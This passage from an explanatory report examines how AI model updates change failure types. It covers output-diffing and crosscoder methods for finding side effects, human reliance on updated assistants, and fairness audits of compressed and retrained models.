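| Gemma | Repeats itself | 94.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemini preview | Presents information in tables | 96.5% | 11.4% |

The harmful advice appeared in only about 17 of the 500 cases, but the judge picked the fine-tuned model every time. The evidence for false information is weaker than it looks, because the judge's instructions limited it to the texts provided, so it could not look anything up. In the Gemma experiment, the method found several side effects of the training but missed the assumption about gender.

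The Gemini comparison is the closest of the three to an ordinary update. A simple count confirmed that the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. But the hypotheses were only 63% accurate on average, compared with more than 87% in the other two experiments, and the published examples all concern layout and style. The experiment therefore shows that the method can detect undocumented changes in a real release, but not that it can find new failures. The fine-tuned models may also be unusually easy to tell apart from their originals. *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces* reports that such training affects how a model processes even unrelated text, and adds that these models may be poor stand-ins for models trained more broadly.

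Kempf and colleagues also tried a method from Jiang and colleagues that, like the first, needs only the two versions' answers. It passes the answers through a third model and records which of that model's internal features they activate. The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency overall, but the descriptions from Jiang's method were more literal. For the Gemini preview, the first method reported more tables, while Jiang's reported more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that draw the tables. Jiang's method was better at detecting mathematical notation, but it missed that the fine-tuned Qwen's answers were about one seventh as long as the original's. Plain descriptions of behaviour are more useful for finding failures, because a person has to judge from the description whether a change matters.

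Other researchers have found clearer failures by comparing a model's answers before and after a change. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, examined a Llama model whose weights had been edited to change ten facts. The edited model often described entertainers as political figures with links to the USSR or Albania, apparently because one of the edits concerned Albania's capital. A benchmark of yes-or-no questions had shown almost no change. *AuditBench* (2026) compared retrained models with the original and found that the retrained models sometimes invented facts and wandered off topic, even though they had kept about 95% of their performance on instruction-following tests.

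### Prompts and rare failures

No method of this kind can find a failure that the prompts don't trigger. When Kempf and colleagues looked into the missed gender assumption, they found that only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing it. Even on those, fewer than 7% of answers from either version assumed a female user. But the fine-tuned model did assume one on questions such as what to wear to a wedding. A search using general prompts could easily miss this fault, even though an update that had it would give many men advice meant for women.

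Pope and colleagues saw a similar effect in a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books. On prompts about personality and values, none of their 135 hypotheses held up. On prompts that asked the model to complete statements about people and other subjects, about 10 of 50 hypotheses held up, mostly because the model now left blanks or gave vague or wrong answers. Each hypothesis cost about nine cents to generate and test, so a developer can afford to try many sets of prompts.

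A language model can also write the prompts. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an agent questions both versions and uses their answers to choose its next questions. The agent found that Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes missed an indentation error because it ran two lines of a user's code together, while Gemini 3 Flash caught the error. But when asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always wrote about a man, often named Elias Thorne, whereas the older model varied both the name and the gender. The update had fixed one type of failure and introduced another, although the researchers only spot-checked their findings and did not measure how often either failure occurred.

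When the researchers planted odd behaviours in a model, the agent was better at identifying the behaviours than the conditions under which they appeared. It also missed the gender assumption in the same Gemma model, although it could have asked about weddings. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning produces other, more noticeable differences, so an agent that chooses its own prompts may still miss a subtle one.

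Rare failures are harder still. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests has about a 10% chance of appearing even once in 1,000 prompts, and Kempf and colleagues' method needs several similar differences to form a group. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* offers a way round this for developers who can see the score that each version gives to every possible next token:

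amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

Choosing words by the amplified scores exaggerates whatever the update changed. Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and then asked it an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage. About 1 in 10,000 answers were harmful without amplification, compared with 1 in 30 with α set to 0.3. Amplification makes a failure easier to find but greatly inflates its rate, so the developer has to measure the rate on the ordinary model.

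### Comparing internal features

Some researchers look for differences inside the models, which could reveal a tendency that the test prompts don't bring out. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token of text it processes. A crosscoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild two models' activations on the same text from a single dictionary of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as legal language. A shared feature helps to rebuild both models' activations, while an exclusive feature helps to rebuild only one model's.

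Crosscoders tend to miss exclusive features, those found in only one model, because a feature that serves both models reduces the total error more. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes how this can hide the effects of narrow fine-tuning. Crosscoders can also mark shared features as exclusive, and *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) traces some of these mistakes to the way crosscoders learn. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model so that fewer exclusive features would be missed. On artificial data with known answers, this recovered more of the truly exclusive features but usually raised more false alarms.

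Jiralerspong and Bricken used the method to compare models with different designs, looking for features that only one of the models had. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B had one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, along with narrower ones for Hong Kong, Taiwan and China's foreign lending. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had one for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political features, but they had not known about the copyright feature, so it is better evidence that the method can discover something new.

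They checked these features by steering, which means adding a feature to the activations or subtracting it while the model writes. Qwen normally refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Subtracting the party feature produced a more truthful answer, and adding it produced propaganda. Adding the copyright feature to gpt-oss-20b made it refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

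The researchers checked whether a feature was exclusive to one model by translating it into the other model's activations with a separate method and comparing the effects of steering. All the main features received the top exclusivity score, but so did features for hiking trails and web-programming terms. A high score therefore helps little in finding differences that matter.

Most of the exclusive features were of no use to an auditor. Each model had 6,553 of them, and 5,129 of Qwen's and 4,133 of Llama's were active and interpretable. Of these, Anthropic's Claude flagged 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama as potentially important, but most concerned general safety topics. Many also had a counterpart among the other model's supposedly exclusive features. For example, both models had a feature for hacking instructions, and they refused such requests in similar ways. The features found also varied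 across the five training runs with reserved sections. The party feature appeared in all five, the American exceptionalism feature in four and the Hong Kong feature in two.

The evidence for crosscoders is weakest when comparing a model with a retrained copy of it, the comparison a developer is most likely to need. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their method struggled with this in early tests. Anthropic researchers, writing in the company's interpretability series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, found that the features exclusive to each version were similar in number and kind. Crosscoders also require the models' weights, which outside auditors of commercial systems rarely have.

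### From a difference to a failure type

A difference found in the outputs counts as a failure type only after someone has judged it harmful and measured how often it occurs. For example, additional tables are harmless to most readers but could break a program that expects plain text.

Suppose the developer of the assistant with 10,000 requests searches for differences, and one hypothesis is that the new version gives exact dates more often when people ask about official deadlines. On 500 new requests, the judge finds this behaviour in 15 cases and attributes it to the new version in 14. The difference looks real, but it is an improvement if the dates are right.

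The developer therefore defines the failure as stating a deadline that does not match the official one. If a tenth of all requests concern deadlines, the 500 requests include only about 50 of them, too few to measure an error rate. So the developer collects 2,000 new questions about deadlines and runs both versions on them. People who don't know which version wrote each answer then check the dates against official sources:

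| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct date | 900 | 1,300 |
| Wrong date | 30 (1.5%) | 110 (5.5%) |
| No date | 1,070 | 590 |

Human checkers are worth paying for because a language model can judge inconsistently. The judge used by Kempf and colleagues counted the phrase "especially for women" in one answer as a sign that the model assumed a female user, but not in another answer to the same prompt.

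If 90 questions get a wrong date only from the new version and 10 only from the old one, McNemar's statistic is 64, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Across all requests, wrong deadlines rise from 15 to 55 per 10,000, which would account for 40 of the 200 extra fabrications in the original example. The developer still has to weigh the 80 additional wrong dates among the 2,000 answers against the 400 additional correct ones. Someone appealing against the loss of a benefit could lose the right to appeal because of a wrong date, but would only have to look the date up if the answer didn't include one. If the developer decides that the wrong dates matter, it can add the checked questions to the regression suite as a slice.

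## Experiments with people who rely on the updated system

The harm from a wrong answer depends partly on whether anyone checks it. People who use a system for long enough learn where it tends to fail, so they check its answers there and accept the rest. Suppose the users in the example of 10,000 requests had learned to check exactly the 500 that the old version got wrong. They would have caught every failure before the update. Afterward, they would still check those 500 and would accept the 200 new failures, even though the error rate stayed at 5%.

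### A game with a fallible assistant

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this idea on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They describe the experiment in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, a short version of their paper *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. Each game had 150 rounds. In each round, an AI called Marvin labelled an object on the screen as defective or not. The worker could accept the label or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right label but earned nothing. Accepting the label earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong.

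Because the true labels were random, workers could learn only when to trust Marvin, not how to judge the objects themselves. Marvin's errors followed a rule about visible features, such as failing on blue squares. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so always accepting its answer earned (0.8 × 4) − (0.2 × 16) = 0 cents a round on average, the same as always computing. Only workers who learned the rule could expect to earn more.

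At round 75, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. One group received a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. For example, if Marvin had failed on blue squares, it now failed only on small blue squares. Another group received an incompatible update, after which Marvin failed on some objects it had previously labelled correctly. For a third group, accuracy rose but the error rule stayed the same.

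The compatible update improved the joint results of the workers and the AI, Marvin. The incompatible update made those results worse than they were with no update, even though Marvin had become more accurate. Performance rose as workers learned the original rule, then levelled off. The incompatible update disrupted performance, which settled again only after workers had learned the new rule.

### How the team loses when the AI improves

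The game's payoffs show how large the loss can be. Take 100 objects, of which the old Marvin gets 20 wrong. After a compatible update, it fails on 15 of those 20. After the most incompatible update possible, it fails on 15 objects that it used to get right. The worker's earnings in cents are:

| What the worker checks | Old version (80%) | Compatible update (85%) | Incompatible update (85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
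| The old version's failures | 320 | 320 | 20 |
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| The current version's failures | 320 | 340 | 340 |

A worker who keeps checking the old failures accepts the other 80 objects. After the incompatible update, Marvin is right on 65 of these and wrong on 15, so the worker earns (65 × 4) − (15 × 16) = 20 cents. Each new failure costs this worker 20 cents, because they lose 16 cents instead of earning 4. A repaired failure is worth nothing until the worker stops checking it, and then it is worth only 4 cents. In McNemar's test, by contrast, one repair cancels one new failure.

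The same incompatible update helps a worker who never learned the old rule and accepts everything the system suggests. An average over all users could therefore hide a loss among the most experienced.

The payoffs also made a loss very likely in this experiment. A worker who has fully learned the new rule earns 0.2 cents more per round than under the old one, or 15 cents over the 75 rounds after the update, and missing a single new failure costs more than that. A loss is therefore unsurprising among workers who had mastered the old rule. It is more informative that enough workers had learned the old rule for the group's results to worsen.

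### Which errors people can learn

An update can disrupt only what people have already learned, and some error patterns are much easier to learn than others. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used the same game without updates, with 25 workers per condition. Workers earned more when a single combination of features described Marvin's errors than when two did. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features.

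One worker had to discover that Marvin failed on small circles. After some losses, the worker began checking small red circles, but then lost money on small blue ones. Most of this worker's wrong decisions came before about round 45. If relearning after an update takes as long, it would take up more than half of the rounds that followed the update in the other experiment.

Workers also learned rules that held only some of the time, provided that Marvin never failed on objects that didn't fit the rule. But when Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, the share of workers making the best choice stayed close to 50%. When errors are this scattered, an update that moves them does less of this harm because users haven't learned accurately where the system fails.

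The update experiment is good evidence of cause and effect because the researchers controlled both the update and the payoffs. But the game made the rules unusually easy to learn. Workers got feedback after every decision, whereas a doctor may not find out for weeks whether a prediction was right. Workers also had a perfect way to check any answer but no knowledge of their own, while a doctor might recognise a new error from experience. *Beyond Accuracy* excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless ones, which probably also removed some who tried and failed to learn.

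The game also has only one kind of error, so it can't show the effect of a change in failure type. A user can see a refusal without checking anything, but a fabricated answer looks like a correct one. If an update replaces refusals with fabrications, more errors may go unnoticed even if the same requests fail.

### Trading accuracy for compatibility

Bansal and colleagues simulated updates in three areas where mistakes have serious consequences, to test whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates. They trained an old model on 200 cases and a new one on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The ranking score in the table measures how well a model orders cases by risk; guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect order scores 1. Compatibility here means backward trust compatibility, the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right.

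| Prediction | Ranking score, logistic regression | Compatibility | Ranking score, neural network | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Failure to repay a loan | 0.72 to 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | 0.68 to 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.71 to 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every update improved the ranking score, but the new models got wrong between 24% and 60% of the cases the old models had gotten right. A new model that loses 60% of the old one's right answers can match its accuracy only if the old model was right at most 62.5% of the time. A better ranking score does not guarantee more right answers, so the update with the 60% loss may not have been an improvement for someone acting on the model's yes-or-no predictions.

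Bansal and colleagues then changed the training objective. A model normally learns by reducing a loss, which is large when it gives the right answer a low probability. They added a penalty for new errors:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss on cases the old model got right)

With λ = 0 this is ordinary training, and with λ = 1 the cases that the old model got right count double. As λ rises, the new model keeps more of the old right answers but has less room to improve on other cases. In all three areas, the researchers could gain some compatibility with little loss of performance, but high compatibility required a substantial loss. They also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, either on every case or only where the old model was right. Both versions gave worse trade-offs because the old model's probabilities were poor training targets.

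These simulations involved no users, and the game used error rules the researchers wrote, so neither experiment tested whether people do better with a model trained under the new objective. The penalty also treats every new error alike, although Bansal and colleagues distinguish errors that users would accept from those they would catch. An update is "locally compatible" with a user if it introduces no errors on cases where that user rightly trusted the old version, so a locally compatible update can still introduce errors on cases the user always checks.

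### Compatibility for each user

People use a system for different things, so the same update can be compatible for one user and not for another. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who specialises in moles on the face. An update raises an AI's overall accuracy on skin moles from 70% to 90%, but lowers its accuracy on facial moles to 60%.

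Their method gives extra weight to cases from a user's own history. They tried eight weightings, which differ in whether the ordinary loss and the penalty for new errors cover everyone's cases, the user's own, or both. For each user, they chose the weighting that gave the best trade-off on validation data, then compared it with Bansal and colleagues' method on test data.

Personalisation improved the trade-off by an average of 22.7% in one set of ten students' records and 21.3% in another, but a few students account for much of the improvement. One student's trade-off improved by 307%, while the median improvements were about 10% and 4%. In each set, personalisation made the trade-off worse for three of the ten students, by up to 12%.

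Martinez and colleagues also treated each group of people as a single user. When they chose a weighting separately for each group, all ten groups in two data sets did at least slightly better. When they used one weighting for everyone, some groups did worse. On data about reoffending, one weighting applied the ordinary loss to everyone's cases but penalised new errors only on the group's own cases. It improved the trade-off by 9.5% for African-American defendants but worsened it by 8.2% for white defendants, 10.3% for Hispanic defendants and 12.1% for others. The reverse weighting, which applied the ordinary loss only to the group's own cases and penalised new errors on everyone's, worsened the trade-off by 9.1% for African-American defendants and improved it slightly for the rest. On census data about income, several weightings made the trade-off about 15 to 22% worse for people recorded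 as someone's child or as another relative.

A follow-up paper by Martinez, Gal and colleagues, *Improving the Performance-Compatibility Tradeoff with Personalized Objective Functions*, tested personalisation on 100 users in each of three data sets, with their records kept in time order. Personalisation was better on average in all three, but it beat the ordinary method in only 16 to 26% of individual tests. It may have tied in many of the others, because the procedure could select the ordinary method.

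The models predicted the behaviour of students and defendants, who did not use the predictions themselves. Teachers and judges would read the output, so they would be the ones at risk of trusting a new error. The results therefore show that a developer can protect some people's cases better than others', but they do not show that doing so improves anyone's decisions.

### Whether people notice an update

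Users could protect themselves by checking more after an update if they knew it had happened. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to identify faces in American Civil War photographs with the help of face-recognition software. Each person did eight searches, and the researchers randomly used an old model or a much better new one for each without saying which. People correctly judged whether the model had changed since the previous search 48.9% of the time. They reported a change in 57% of cases where the model had changed and 62% of cases where it hadn't, so their reports were useless as evidence of an update. Most searches used a new photograph, which probably made an unchanged model seem different.

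People found 56% of the correct matches in the old model's results and 63% in the new model's. The researchers call the improvement marginal, but those figures leave out matches that the software failed to retrieve. In a separate benchmark, the old model retrieved 54% of the correct matches and the new one 76%. Multiplying the two rates suggests that people using the old model found about 30% of all correct matches, and people using the new one about 48%. The update seems to have helped considerably without people recognising it.

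Showing people both versions helps, but the choice of examples matters. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected the moves of a simple game-playing agent and then judged whether an updated agent was better. When people watched both agents on the board where they had just given corrections, they judged harmful updates correctly only 42% of the time, even though the researchers had warned them that updates could make the agent worse. When they watched a board chosen to maximize the difference between the agents' scores, they were right 72.7% of the time. A developer could similarly show users the new failures from a paired comparison, but this can only reveal failures the developer has already found.

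### Language-model assistants

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested how people adjust their reliance on a language-model assistant when its version changes. The closest evidence concerns assistants with different track records. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for the right or the wrong answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the right one 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time.

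People who get no feedback are therefore unlikely to learn the pattern of failures that an incompatible update would change. They are still exposed to new failures, because they follow wrong advice about as readily as right advice. The effect that Bansal and colleagues found is more likely among users who soon learn whether an answer worked, such as programmers who run the code they receive. However, Jones and colleagues varied only how often the assistant was right, not which kinds of questions it got wrong, and each person had only five conversations.

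Some people may decide what to check based on how much depends on the answer, rather than on where they have seen errors before. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of language-model users, 49% said that encountering made-up answers had not changed their trust, and 31% said they had lost a lot of trust. Participants also tended to trust an answer less when more depended on it. Someone who checks every important answer is at less risk when an update changes where errors occur.

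A developer could run the missing experiment during a gradual release by randomly giving the old or the new version to both experienced and new users. The developer would measure how often people act on a wrong answer by having someone verify a sample of the answers they accepted. If the new version increases that rate among experienced users but not among new users, outdated expectations are a likely cause. If it increases the rate equally in both groups, the new errors are probably harder to spot.

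## Audits of which groups bear the errors

An audit by group measures a system's errors separately for different groups of people. To audit an update, the auditor measures both versions this way and compares the results. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) ran an early controlled test of whether a change that barely affects overall accuracy can affect some groups much more than others.

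They trained an image classifier to judge whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. They also trained pruned versions, which means that they deleted most of the network's weights during training. Deleting 95% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. Blond women made up 14% of the training photographs and blond men only 0.85%. A false positive here is a person without blond hair whom the model labels blond, and a false negative is a blond person it misses. These are the approximate rates before and after pruning, averaged over ten models:

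| | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 4.1% to 4.4% | 19% to 27% |
| Men | 0.9% to 1.4% | 63% to 68% |
| Younger men | 0.81% to 0.85% | 60% to 66% |
| Older men | 1.1% to 2.3% | 67% to 72% |

The false positive rate rose by about half among men and by only 6% among women. Most of the rise among men came from older men, whose rate doubled. Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression amplifies bias against under-represented groups. But false negatives rose by 40% among women and 8% among men, and total errors rose by about a quarter in both sexes. The men's false positive rate also started so low that the increase was less than half a percentage point. The evidence of amplified bias is stronger for age, since total errors rose by 36% among older people and 21% among younger ones.

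The pruning method also matters. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that well-chosen techniques can remove up to about 90% of a network's weights without adding bias.

Compressed language models show a similar pattern. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) tested ten models, each compressed in five ways, on 13 tests of social bias. On two multiple-choice tests, 13 to 14% of responses changed even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. Across the compressed versions of one Qwen model, biased answers became about 10 points less common for questions about short people and 7 points more common for questions about men.

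Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, found instead that compression generally had similar effects across groups. The two findings are compatible. When Hua and colleagues averaged over all their compressed models, the changes shrank to −1.1 points for short people and +1.6 for men. Compression therefore seems to have no consistent effect on either group, but the particular model a developer releases may still have changed a lot. Hua and colleagues' most extreme figures, a fall of 14.1 points for short people and a rise of 18.6 for men, need more caution. They come from two different models, although the paper's discussion presents them as a spread within one, and the largest changes among so many models and groups will be partly due to chance.

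### Ten years of surgical risk models

*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) is the longest study of model updates and gaps between groups. It used records of 1,739,666 surgical cases at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals from 2013 to 2023. The researchers trained three models on the 2013 cases, one each to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then ran two versions of each model on the next ten years of records, leaving one frozen and recalibrating the other whenever its predicted risks drifted too far from actual outcomes. They recalibrated the death model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times.

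Recalibration converts each old risk score into a new one. If patients with a score of 8% turn out to get pneumonia 6% of the time, their new score is 6%. Davis and colleagues recalibrated for all patients together, as hospitals usually do, without considering race or sex. Recalibrating this way can't correct an error that affects only one group, because two patients with the same old score get the same new one. It can still change the gap between groups, because one group may have more patients than another near the cutoff for high risk, which was 3.7% for the pneumonia model.

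The researchers measured accuracy, which is the share of patients the model correctly classified as high-risk or low-risk, and calibration error, which is the typical distance between predicted risks and observed rates. Updating had different effects on different gaps:

| Model and groups | Measure | Gap in the frozen model | Gap with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission, women and men | Accuracy | Widened | Returned to near its original size |
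| Death, women and men | Accuracy | Widened | Widened less |
| Readmission, Black and White patients | Accuracy | Stable | Stable |
| Pneumonia, Black and White patients | Accuracy | Widened | Still widened |
| Pneumonia, women and men | Calibration error | Narrowed | Stable, and larger than the frozen model's in later years |

The last row shows that a gap between groups can narrow because one group's results got worse. The frozen pneumonia model's calibration held steady for women and worsened for men, which narrowed the gap. Recalibration then improved predictions for both sexes, but it widened the gap because it helped men more, who accounted for 91% of cases. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have preferred the frozen model, even though it was worse for both sexes.

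The frozen pneumonia model's accuracy gap between the sexes widened over the same years, so whether the model was becoming more or less fair depended on the measure. The paper is inconsistent about whether updating helped with this gap, reporting no detectable effect in its statistical results but some improvement in its discussion.

Accuracy can mislead about which group is worse off. In 2013 all three models were 9 to 12.5 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, mainly because they wrongly flagged fewer women as high-risk. But the share of readmissions that the readmission model caught was 14 points lower for women than for men. For pneumonia the difference was 18 points, though the data included so few women that it could plausibly have been anywhere from 1 to 34.

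Updating the readmission model also changed the type of error for patients as a whole. Over the decade, the frozen model caught a growing share of readmissions but also raised more false alarms. Recalibration restored its accuracy, but the model then caught a smaller share of readmissions than it had in 2013.

Davis, Walsh and Matheny had named the problem "fairness drift" three years before this study, in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022). They pointed out that hospitals had no guidance on when to pause a tool because of it.

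The data used to retrain a model can also affect the gaps between groups. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) repeatedly retrained models that predict dangerous blood sugar levels in young people with diabetes. They report that retraining on only the latest batch of data consistently increased these gaps. Their averages support this for age, parental education and income, but not for sex. The gap between boys and girls in the share of high-risk weeks caught was 13 points after retraining on the latest batch and 16 points after retraining on all past data. The study had only 496 participants, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

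### How an audit can get the change wrong

Even a careful audit can misjudge how an update affected a gap. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, studied a common measure:

change in disparity = size of the updated model's gap − size of the frozen model's gap

The gap might be the difference between two groups' true positive rates, meaning the share of people with a condition whom the model flags. The measure ignores which group does better, and a negative result means the update reduced the gap.

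In their example, the frozen model flags 50% of the people with the condition in each group. The updated model flags 50% in one group and 55% in the other, so the gap between groups has grown from zero to 5 points. An auditor tests both models on 2,000 people with the condition from the first group and 500 from the second.

The frozen model's true gap is zero, but its measured rates will almost always differ by chance. The standard error of the difference is √(0.25 / 2,000 + 0.25 / 500) = 2.5 percentage points. Positive and negative differences would average out to zero over many audits, but the gap is measured as an absolute value, so a difference of −3 counts as 3. The frozen model's measured gap therefore averages 1.99 points. The updated model's gap is far enough from zero that its measured sign rarely changes, so its measured gap averages 5.04 points, close to the true value of 5. On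 average, the measured increase is 5.04 − 1.99 = 3.05 points, when the true increase is 5.

The problem is worse with smaller groups:

| People with the condition in each group | True increase | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 and 100 | 5 points | 0.9 points |
| 100 and 400 | 5 points | 1.7 points |
| 500 and 2,000 | 5 points | 3.0 points |

Repeating the audit doesn't remove this bias. Averaging over ten reporting periods cuts the random scatter by about two thirds, but the estimates then cluster more tightly around the wrong number. In Ceross and Zhu's simulations with the largest groups, a standard 95% confidence interval contained the true value in only 12% of audits. The audits were still useful for detecting the direction of change, since 58% reported an increase and none reported a decrease.

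The estimated change in disparity can also have the wrong sign. In one of Ceross and Zhu's simulated cases, with groups of 25 and 100, the disparity grew by 5 points in seven periods and shrank by 5 points in the other three, for an average increase of 2 points. The average estimate, however, works out to a reduction of roughly 0.4 points. The bias hid most of the growth because the frozen model had little or no gap in those seven periods, but most of the shrinkage remained visible because both models had large gaps in the other three.

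An auditor can avoid this bias by recording which group has the higher error rate. In the example of 10,000 requests, the smaller group's error rate rose by 5 percentage points and the larger group's fell by 1.25. With 200 flips in each group, as before, the 95% confidence interval for this 6.25-point difference is about 4.8 to 7.7 points.

### More verdicts, more mistakes

The way an auditor calculates the confidence interval can also change the conclusion. Ceross and Zhu used the bootstrap, which draws thousands of random samples from the audit data, with replacement, and recalculates the estimate for each one. The percentile method takes the middle 95% of those estimates as the interval. The basic method flips that interval around the original estimate. If the estimated change in disparity is −2 points and the percentile interval runs from −3.4 to 0.2, the basic interval runs from −4.2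 to −0.6. For an auditor who counts only changes of more than half a point, the percentile interval is inconclusive, but the basic interval supports a claim that updating reduced the disparity.

Ceross and Zhu compared the two methods on 2,000 simulated audits of models whose true change in disparity they knew:

| | Percentile method | Basic method |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong verdicts | 3 | 43 |
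| Inconclusive | 1,919 | 1,581 |

The two methods used the same data, the same random samples and intervals of the same width. The basic method gave nearly five times as many correct verdicts, but 10% of its verdicts were wrong, compared with 4% for the percentile method. Thirteen of the wrong verdicts were false findings of reduced disparity, which a company could use to defend an update that had made the disparity worse.

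Neither method is always better. In the example with a true increase of 5 points, the basic method's interval contained the true value in 69% of audits, compared with 12% for the other method, and the basic method also detected the increase more often. Auditors should therefore choose the method and the smallest change that matters before they see the results, because otherwise they may be tempted to keep whichever method gives a verdict.

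A smaller gap in error rates between groups doesn't show that anyone is better off. If a model catches 90% of cases in one group and 80% in another, an update that lowers the first rate to 80% eliminates the gap without helping anyone. Ceross and Zhu found something similar in models that predict employment from US census records. In one analysis, updating reduced the gap in false positive rates between Black and White people by 0.7 points, but the false positive rate for Black people rose by 0.6 points. When the researchers weighted each record by the number of people it represented, the gap grew by 0.5 points instead, although the predictions were the same. They recommend publishing each group's rates under both versions, along with the number of people in each group and the weighting.

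### Auditing a model before it changes

Regulators would benefit from an audit that still held after the next update. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) works out mathematically when this is possible. In its set-up, the auditor sees a sample of the current model's decisions but doesn't know what kind of model made them. The owner plans to replace the model and tells the auditor what class of models the replacement will come from, such as decision trees of a certain size. The auditor measures the current gap between two groups in the share of people who receive a positive decision, such as a loan, then looks for replacements that would keep the gap the same.

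Ajarra and Basu prove results for two versions of this task. A weak audit only has to find one suitable replacement, which is possible only if the class of models is limited in how many ways it can distribute decisions between the groups. The more flexible the class, the more data the auditor needs, and halving the margin of error takes about four times as much data. A strong audit has to find every suitable replacement and reject all the others. This is possible for any finite list of models, but for an infinite class Ajarra and Basu can only estimate what share of the models would be suitable. If the class is so flexible that its models could fit any pattern of decisions, neither audit is possible with any amount of data.

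An audit of the current model therefore provides little information about later versions unless the owner commits to a limited set of replacements and keeps to it. The main proofs also concern positive decisions, not errors. A bank could approve half of the applicants in each group before and after an update but, in one group, start rejecting reliable borrowers and approving people who will default. The gap in approval rates would stay at zero while that group's errors increased. Ajarra and Basu explain how their framework could extend to errors, but anyone auditing the composition of failures would still need to check each new version.

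### Groups nobody thought to check

Audits usually cover groups such as race, sex and age, but an update can harm a group that nobody had thought of as one. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, studied a model that predicts which emergency patients will need admission to hospital. A hospital could use its scores to decide whom to see first. The researchers updated the model by adding laboratory results, which some patients did not yet have three hours after arrival. For comparison, they retrained the model on its original inputs. They then checked how many of the patients who were eventually admitted had been among the 20% with the highest scores:

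| Admitted patients in the top 20% | Retrained on original inputs | Updated with laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35.9% | 38.4% |
| With laboratory results | 37.5% | 41.6% |
| Without laboratory results | 18.8% | 4.2% |

The update helped overall, but the model found far fewer of the seriously ill patients who hadn't been tested. In a typical test set, about 889 admitted patients had no laboratory results, and the number of them on the list fell from about 167 to 38. At a second hospital, the share of such patients on the list fell from 22.6% to 4.9%.

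Much of the loss came from the model learning that untested patients tend to be less ill, which is true on average. The update made the predicted risks for these patients more accurate. The retrained model predicted an average chance of admission of 33.9% and the updated model 26.7%, while the true figure was 22.7%. An audit of calibration would therefore have shown an improvement. An audit by race would probably have shown one too, because the updated model found more of the tested patients in every racial group, and more than nine in ten admitted patients had been tested.

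Once the researchers knew about the problem, they could easily fix it by giving untested patients the same share of places on the list as before. This raised the share of admitted untested patients who were on the list to 18.7%, and lowered the share for all admitted patients only from 38.4% to 38.1%. But among untested Black patients, the list included 11.7% of those admitted, down from 14.2% under the retrained model.

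The groups in an audit can also be hospitals. *Regulating AI Adaptation* describes models that detect collapsed lungs on X-rays. Retraining them on data from new hospitals made them significantly worse at the original hospital.

Hooker and colleagues propose a way to look for affected groups when the data have no group labels. They compare many copies of the original model with many compressed copies and rank the photographs by how much the predictions differ. Suppose 24 of 30 original models label a photograph blond, but only 12 of 30 compressed models do. The "blond" and "not blond" counts each change by 12, so the photograph scores 24. A person then looks through the highest-scoring photographs for anything they have in common. In the blond-hair experiment, uncommon attributes appeared more often among the photographs that compression affected than in the training data.

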